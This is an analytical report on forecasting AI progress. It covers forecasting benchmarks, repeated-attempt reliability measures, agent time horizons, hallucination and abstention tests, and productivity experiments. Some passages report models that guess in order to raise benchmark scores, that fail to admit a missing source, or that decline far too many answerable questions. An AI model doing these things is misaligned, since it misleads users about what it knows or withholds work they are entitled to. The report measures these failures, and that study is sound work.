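AI systems have recently become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its general benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals' lead had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

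Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity on ForecastBench because superforecasters last took part in 2024, so improving systems are being compared with an old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

On some ForecastBench questions, the systems are also given the current prediction-market price, which already combines many people's judgement. *The Copier Line* analyses 527 entries and finds that 442 did significantly worse than that price, while none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore look skilled by staying close to the price. Detailed questions about the next model often have no market, and then a system would have no price to follow.

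In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models forecast scientific progress. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, into more than 17,000 questions. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to predict whether an advance would happen, by what method and when.

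The models were good at picking the method from four options, with GPT-5.4 right 79% of the time. On whether an advance would happen, all six scored close to 50%, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". They dated advances too late, typically by 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the much older GPT-4o. They dated advances in AI more accurately than those in biology, physics or medicine.

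These results are less damning than they look. Many of the yes-or-no questions pair a real finding with a slightly altered version, which tests knowledge of detail more than foresight. GPT-5.4 did no better on them when the advances came before its training data ended, so ignorance of the future can't be the main problem. The questions about dates have a selection effect like the one in the 2022 survey. They cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, which excludes slower ones, so even an unbiased forecaster's predicted dates would tend to look too late.

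Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background information on 100 advances in AI. People were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the participants answered after many of the events had taken place. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may still have half-remembered the outcome. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so it is a poor proxy for today's forecasting systems.

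A question about a result that was still unknown avoids these problems. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would pass 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. One question proves little, but other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

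Forecasts about future models are often also conditional, for example on how fast compute grows. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts expect them to improve only gradually. The systems also learn from human-written text, including years of overly cautious forecasts about AI, so when they agree with human forecasters about the next model, both may be repeating the same mistake.

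## Repeated tests and reliability

Most benchmark forecasts, including the accurate ones, predict an average score. A firm can't tell from an average whether a model that handled January's invoices correctly will also handle February's. To find out, researchers give a model the same task several times, or several versions of it, and count how often all the attempts succeed.

### At least once or every time

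Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its k attempts are independent of one another. Then:

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds (pass^k) = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of eight independent attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once (pass@k), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding every time (pass^k). Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check each proof and needs only one that works, while a firm that lets a model run its payroll unchecked needs pass^k.

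Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent, because some tasks are harder for a model than others. For example, two models could both average 90%. Model A has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it succeeds in all eight attempts on 43% of tasks. Model B always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, so it succeeds in all eight attempts on 90% of tasks. Retries would help model A a great deal but wouldn't help model B.

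Real models fall in between, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, so raising an average score to the eighth power usually underestimates pass^8. The gap between pass@8 and pass^8 can still be very large, as it was on the bookkeeping tasks in *APEX-Accounting*.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this gap on easy questions. People typically answer these in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question has three variants with different names, layouts or details, making a family of four. The benchmark has 136 families, or 544 questions, and 18 models answered each question six times without tools.

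Six answers to a question are enough to estimate pass^4, by calculating the share of the 15 possible sets of four answers that are entirely correct. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% on average and 100% on pass@4, but only 33% on pass^4, because five of the 15 sets contain no wrong answer. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 out of 16.

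| Model | One try | Same question, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question lowered their scores only slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra got four out of four more often than the 91.5% expected if its errors were independent, so it mostly fails the same questions every time. Most of the drop came from the variants. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on whole families, close to the 77.4% expected if its results on the four questions were unrelated. Success on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence of success on the next. A firm that tests a model repeatedly on last month's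 invoices may overestimate how well it will do on next month's.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on whole families rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. A forecast that more inference compute will make models reliable is therefore much better supported for text than for images such as scanned receipts.

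The failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. The 86% also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, below the best models' scores, and nobody tested people repeatedly or on the variants.

The strict measure is still useful for tracking progress once average scores are close to 100%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the shortfall on whole families fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. Claude Fable improved from 49.7% to 73.7% on whole families between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Reliability on simple questions is rising, at least for these two series.

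### How reliable agents are

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers one question, because it takes many steps and its actions have consequences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What it measures |
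|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after a change of wording or data format, or when a tool fails |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The tests covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times, then faced reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

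Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. It remained unpredictable whether a model would succeed on all five runs or only some, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, the models got no better at giving higher confidence to tasks they had solved than to tasks they had failed, which users need in order to decide which results to check.

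The small rise depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, their measure of consistent outcomes is:

C = (2p − 1)²

C equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it 70% of the time, its C drops from 1 to 0.16, even though its chance of five successes in a row has risen from zero to 17%. The researchers wanted a measure that didn't just repeat accuracy, and C shows whether an agent gets the same result each time. For a forecaster who wants to know how many tasks an agent will get right every time, pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row, is the better measure.

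Faulty tests also make agents look less reliable. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the researchers used only the other 26. Agents looked noticeably better calibrated on those, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and the researchers tried only one agent set-up per benchmark.

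A review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks and the judge. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, it adds the requirements of recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo the agent's mistakes) and governability (roughly, whether they can keep control of it). A wrong ledger entry is much less dangerous if someone can reverse it before the agent pays the supplier.

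The newest models in the Princeton tests were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Later models did well on *Humanity's First Exam*, but its questions involve no tools and only one step, so the results can't show whether agents have become equally consistent.

### Time horizons above 50%

METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate, and hardly any employer would accept that for unsupervised work. A fitted METR curve also gives a horizon at any other success rate p:

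horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

As before, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. The figures in its note imply a corrected 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

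Toby Ord had suggested a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with time again measured in human work. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If the failure rate is constant, a half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The uncorrected half-life of 14.5 hours implies 4.7 hours. Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks, and better on very long ones, than a constant rate predicts.

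The failure rate can fall even if an agent doesn't get more careful as it works. If some tasks suit the agent and others don't, the unsuitable ones cause most of the early failures, so the tasks still running after several hours are mostly suitable ones.

The curves disagree far more at 99%, which much useful work requires. The last column below extends each curve to that level for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
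|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull curve, as METR fitted it | 11 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Same slope for every model, with the same adjustment | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |

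The constant rate is already wrong at 80%, so its ten-minute estimate at 99% deserves little trust. METR's standard curve isn't reliable at 99% either. The March correction changed the 80% horizon by only about a tenth, but it moved the 99% horizon from nine seconds to 19. Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect. When METR refit the curve without Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, and the refit would put the 99% horizon at around five minutes.

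More data could settle the matter, but a tester would need about 300 different tasks of a given length, without a single failure, to be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of that length. METR's whole set has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few tasks and because a handful of broken ones would distort the results. A model might also have no 99% horizon, since it could fail 2% of tasks however short they are.

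METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50%, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that the speed-up since 2024 is less clear at 80%. Even if the growth rate is the same, the forecast date depends heavily on the starting horizon, which differs between the curves used to estimate it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months from February 2026, the 99% horizon would reach one hour in November 2026 under the constant failure rate, in May 2028 under METR's standard curve, and in October 2028 under the Weibull curve.

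### The argument for a reliability ceiling

All of these extrapolations assume that reliability can keep rising. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling that no amount of scaling can lift, because a model can't supply information that its input doesn't contain. The ceiling is defined as:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

- X is the input, such as a prompt with attached files.
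- Y is the correct output.
- H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, measured in bits.
- I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes.

Suppose a payment is equally likely to belong to any of eight accounts, which is three bits of uncertainty. The invoice narrows the choice to two, which removes two of the three bits, so R* is 2/3. Even the best possible model would have to guess between those two and would be right half the time. R* is therefore the share of uncertainty that the invoice removes, which forecasters shouldn't confuse with the maximum success rate.

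The proof rests on a standard result in information theory, that processing data can't add information about something outside it. It assumes that the model sees only X and that any randomness in its answer has nothing to do with the missing facts. Under those assumptions the result holds for any size or design of model. Majumdar then divides the gap below 100% into a part that more context could close and a part that depends on taste or judgement and has no settled answer. This gives three kinds of task:

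| Kind of task | Examples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The input determines the answer | Arithmetic, formal proofs, fully specified code | 100% |
| Missing facts would determine it | Factual questions, diagnosis, code with a vague specification | Below 100%, but more context can raise it to 100% |
| The answer depends on taste | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Permanently below 100% |

The argument is sound, but it limits next year's models less than it may seem to. It sets no ceiling below 100% for arithmetic or well-specified code, and it doesn't show how close today's models are to the ceiling on other tasks. A larger model can still improve by using the input better, for example by picking up a detail in a contract that a smaller model missed. As evidence that ceilings matter in practice, the paper shows that the best models' scores have clustered well below the maximum on most writing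 benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks where scores have clustered, they are near 100%. Noisy grading of essays could produce the same pattern.

A second result puts an upper bound on the reliability of long outputs. If each step has a probability of at least ε of an unacceptable error, the chance of an acceptable output after L steps is at most e^(−εL). With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 37% after 1,000 steps. This assumes that later steps can't repair an earlier error, which is reasonable for a model that writes its answer once from start to finish, but not for an agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug.

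### What tools, checks and retries can do

Tools and searches can raise the ceiling by adding missing facts to the input. In the example of the two accounts, the model could look up how the firm treated the same supplier last month, or ask the owner. This helps only to the extent that the answer exists somewhere and the model detects that it needs to look for it.

Checks stop an error from spreading to later steps. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker slows the decline in long outputs and argues that such checkers are practical for code, where syntax and types can be tested locally. They are much less practical for a poem, because its quality depends on the whole text.

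Retries help only if the attempts differ and there is a way to tell good ones from bad. On *Humanity's First Exam*, four tries at each question with a perfect checker would have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because it kept failing the same questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score would have risen from 68.7% to 83.6%. A second opinion from a different company's model also helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

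Real checkers also miss some errors. Suppose a model gets each bookkeeping task right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through one wrong answer in ten. If the model retries until the checker accepts, and its attempts are independent, 98.9% of the accepted answers will be right. For a month-end close with sixteen tasks, the chance of a fully correct result rises from 19% to 84%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a checker that catches about 97% of wrong answers. Matching the ledger to the bank statement catches a wrong total, but not a payment of the right amount posted to the wrong expense account.

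## Tests of factual accuracy

Developers often announce that a new model hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact, less than the last one. This can mean that the model has learned more facts, answers less often when it lacks the information, or reports the contents of a supplied document more accurately. A larger or better-reasoning model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

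Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions with no documents to consult. Model A answers every question, while model B says "I don't know" to 300 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 140 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 60% | 56% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 14% |
| Wrong, out of the answers given | 40% | 20% |
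| Wrong, out of the questions not answered correctly | 100% | 32% |

Model A has higher accuracy than Model B but makes almost three times as many false statements. It answered 300 more questions than B, getting 40 more right and 260 more wrong. This raises its score in a quiz that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but makes it less useful to anybody who has to find and correct the errors. Testers have used "hallucination rate" for more than one of the last three rows, so rates of 14% and 32% could describe the same model on the same test.

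### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to pretraining and to the way testers score models. Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Anyone who had a model that wrote only true statements could use it as a sorter, by accepting whatever the model considers probable enough. So if the training text isn't enough to sort some kind of statement reliably, it isn't enough to write that kind reliably either. In simplified form:

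share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − corrections

The corrections are small when each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is calibrated, as models usually are straight after pretraining.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using a method from the mathematician Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit holds for any method of learning, so it also applies to a larger model trained on the same text.

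Other errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can therefore fix a miscount, but it can't supply a fact missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable only for models that have just been pretrained, although the title of an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests a broader claim. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

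Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and honesty is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked give no credit for abstaining. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model that has a probability p of being right:

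expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 80% sure should expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at the 75% threshold but lose 1 point at the 90% threshold, so it should abstain at 90%.

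At a penalty of 1, model B in the example beats model A 420 points to 200. At a penalty of 9, both score below zero, and even B should have declined more questions.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores on most tests, but they don't prove that this is why models guess. Hallucination rates vary widely even among models whose developers compete on the same benchmarks. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, June 2026) quotes rates on one test ranging from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers can evidently reduce guessing without benchmark reform.

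There is some direct evidence that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a moderate reward for "I don't know" during RL significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Declining to answer reduces hallucinations, but a model can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed equal knowledge, with 38.8% of their answers matching the facts, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, which makes it much less useful.

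A model can abstain often without being able to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. The models that abstained most on these questions also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so part of their abstention reflected a general tendency not to answer. Hallucination rates also depended on the wording of the question. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

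Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suits short factual questions best. It counts a biography as a single error whether it contains one small mistake or twenty serious ones. They also argue that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing.

### When o3 hallucinated more than o1

In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It included results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people:

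| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

If these figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 declined to answer 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%. By answering more, o3 got 12 percentage points more right and 17 more wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, o3 leads 59 to 47, but subtracting a point for each error puts o1 ahead, 31 to 26. OpenAI attributed the result to o3 making more claims overall and called for more research into the cause.

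The result refutes the assumption that a stronger model must make fewer false statements. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models less truthful in general, because the gap on SimpleQA was much smaller and, as Willison (2025) notes, OpenAI seems to have published no further details of PersonQA. The same trade-off appeared in 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

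### From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2

The most useful public record comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

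net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate, like the last row of the first table, covers only questions that the model didn't get right. Its denominator shrinks as a model learns more, so the rate can rise while the number of false statements falls. The table shows how much this matters. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

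| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | about 37% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

In 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5 and gave about a quarter as many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 took a revised version of the test, but an easier test can't explain the improvement. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

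Most of Fable 5.2's gain over GPT-5 came from answering more questions correctly. Of the questions it can't get right, it still answers more than half wrongly instead of declining, a higher rate than Claude 4.5 Haiku's. *Behold Mythos!* reports the same pattern for Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy and net score but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers to questions it couldn't get right.

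Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. The top three net scores, 64 to 67, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. The Gemini models therefore have net scores no higher than 64, which means they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests only 1.7 billion parameters, has the next lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Even a very small model can have a low rate if it declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong.

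Extra reasoning made little difference to Fable 5.2's accuracy, which rose from 77% at the "high" reasoning setting to 79% at the maximum. One would expect such a small gain if most of its remaining errors concern facts it never stored.

### Figures in developers' own reports

Developers usually test conversations closer to everyday use, which gives much lower error rates. AIgazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2:

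| Model, with reasoning | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's error rate depends on what the tester counts. It is 1% for claims in ordinary conversations, 7% for whole responses and 49% for answers to AA-Omniscience. The rate for responses is higher than the rate for claims because a response contains several claims, any of which could be wrong. The measured improvement between models also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more wrong claims than GPT-5.

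OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. Choosing cases where earlier models had failed also gives a new model an advantage. If some of those failures were due to chance, even an unchanged model would make fewer errors on a second try.

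Models can also get low error rates in these reports by abstaining. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual test wrong, the lowest share of the models compared. It answered "unsure" to 55.2%, so it got at most about a third right.

### Faithfulness to a source

A model relies much less on memorised facts when it summarises a document, and its error rates are usually far lower. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports hallucination rates for GPT-4o of 30% on PersonQA and 1.5% on a test of summaries of about 1,000 public documents. The rates for GPT-4.5 were 19% and 1.2%.

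AI products that have to find their own sources can do much worse than models asked to summarize a document they are given. Voronoi reports that the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. Assistants may pick the wrong article, mix several together or rely on memory, and none of these errors can occur in a test that supplies a single document to summarize.

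An assistant may also fail to admit that it has no source. OpenAI gave models a task that needed a web search and disabled the search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is a clear improvement in honesty about sources, but it doesn't show that Astra reports search results more accurately when the tool works.

### Size, stored facts and retrieval

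Larger models generally store more facts, which is why OpenAI expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse than o3 on PersonQA. But size doesn't determine how often a model guesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, yet its hallucination rate is 94%, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2. arrowtsx concludes that bigger models are not the way forward, but these rates don't measure how many questions each model got right.

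Models can also get facts through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then gave them searchable stores of different sizes. Without retrieval, loss on the right answers fell as model size and training data increased. But the fitted curves were less dependable for facts than for some other tasks. Their predictions for a model size left out of the fit had an average error of 21% on SimpleQA and 5% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

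They then fitted a law for the benefit of retrieval:

fall in loss = C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pretraining tokens. R is the number of tokens in the store, and the other symbols are fitted constants. On SimpleQA, δ is 0.81, so a model ten times larger, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, would gain only about 15% as much from the same store.

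On multiple-choice tests, larger models with more pretraining gained more correct answers from retrieval, which is evidence against the suggestion above that retrieval can replace size. The retrieved passages raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but raised it most relative to the wrong options in large models. Singh and colleagues conclude that retrieval complements what a model has learned but does not uniformly substitute for it.

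Small stores provided most of the benefit, with one token per parameter typically giving 91% of the largest observed gain. Documents that the model had already seen in pretraining gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of new ones. Much of the gain therefore came from facts that were in the pretraining data but that the model couldn't reliably recall. The experiments are weak evidence about how often a frontier model with web search will state something false, because they used a simple search method and models far smaller than commercial ones, and they didn't measure abstention.

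### Which claims are comparable

A claim of fewer hallucinations is comparable across models only if they took the same version of a test, with the same instructions, tools and method of counting:

| Evidence | Fair comparison |
|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy and net score | Any models on the same version, at stated reasoning settings |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Models with similar accuracy |
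| PersonQA | OpenAI models that took the same version |
| Conversations that users flagged | Models in the same system card, allowing for the choice of cases |
| Share of claims that are wrong | Other shares of claims on the same prompts, not shares of responses |
| Errors in summaries | Models given the same documents, not tests of memory |

A forecast that the next model will hallucinate less should give the expected shares of right, wrong and declined answers on a named test. A test of memory does not suit the month-end close, because the facts are in the firm's own records. The model that wrongly released restricted funds in *APEX-Accounting* had misread a report it had been given. A useful forecast for a bookkeeper would predict how often a model misreports an invoice or contract, and how often it asks the owner when a document is missing.

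## Experiments on paid work

A more accurate model saves a worker time only if it shortens the whole job, including the time spent writing instructions and reading the answer. Researchers can measure this by giving some professionals a model and others none, then timing both groups.

### Merali's experiments with stronger and weaker models

Most experiments on paid work compare one model with none, which doesn't show what a better model would add. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no model. They translated short texts from English, and other professionals graded the results. Access to a model cut the average time from ten minutes to about seven. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. The time savings per tenfold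 increase were larger for translators who had been slow on an unaided first task (21.1%) than for those who had been fast (4.9%).

Merali (2025), in a second paper called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes and included evaluating contracts and analysing test results. Each paid $15, or $30 if experienced peers graded the work at 5 or more out of 7. Having any model raised base earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Better models added much less:

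| Change in the model | Kind of work | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | Translation | −12.3% |
| Ten times the training compute | Consulting, data analysis and management | About −6%, could be chance |
| Release a year later | The same three professions | −8% |
| Release a year later | Their analysis and writing tasks | −10.7% |
| Release a year later | Their multi-step tasks with tools | −4.8%, could be chance |

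If task time falls 8% a year, a task that takes 25 minutes with today's model would take about 19 and a half with one released three years later. METR's time horizons more than tripled each year on the long-run trend. A forecaster who expects workers to speed up as fast as horizons grow will therefore be far too optimistic, at least for people who use a chatbot as an assistant. These workers still have to read the task, instruct the model and decide what to keep.

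The 8% yearly gain is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. The calculation also treats unaided workers as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the gain may come from having a model at all rather than from having a newer one. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, but the compute estimate is so imprecise that compute could explain anywhere from none of the gain to all of it.

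The tasks with tools included building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting figures from several very long PDFs and running statistical tests on them. Access to a model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. But participants used the model through a chat window, so they had to carry out most of the steps themselves. Newer models can operate the software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of tasks in business applications, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 41.4%. The 4.8% is therefore a poor basis for forecasting what agents will do.

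Merali's oddest result is that workers who had a model averaged about 4.35 out of 7 for quality on the analysis and writing tasks, whichever model they had. Unaided workers averaged 3.52. Models working alone gained about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. Workers improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. They may have edited the text towards what they would have written themselves, or given the model less information than it had when it worked alone.

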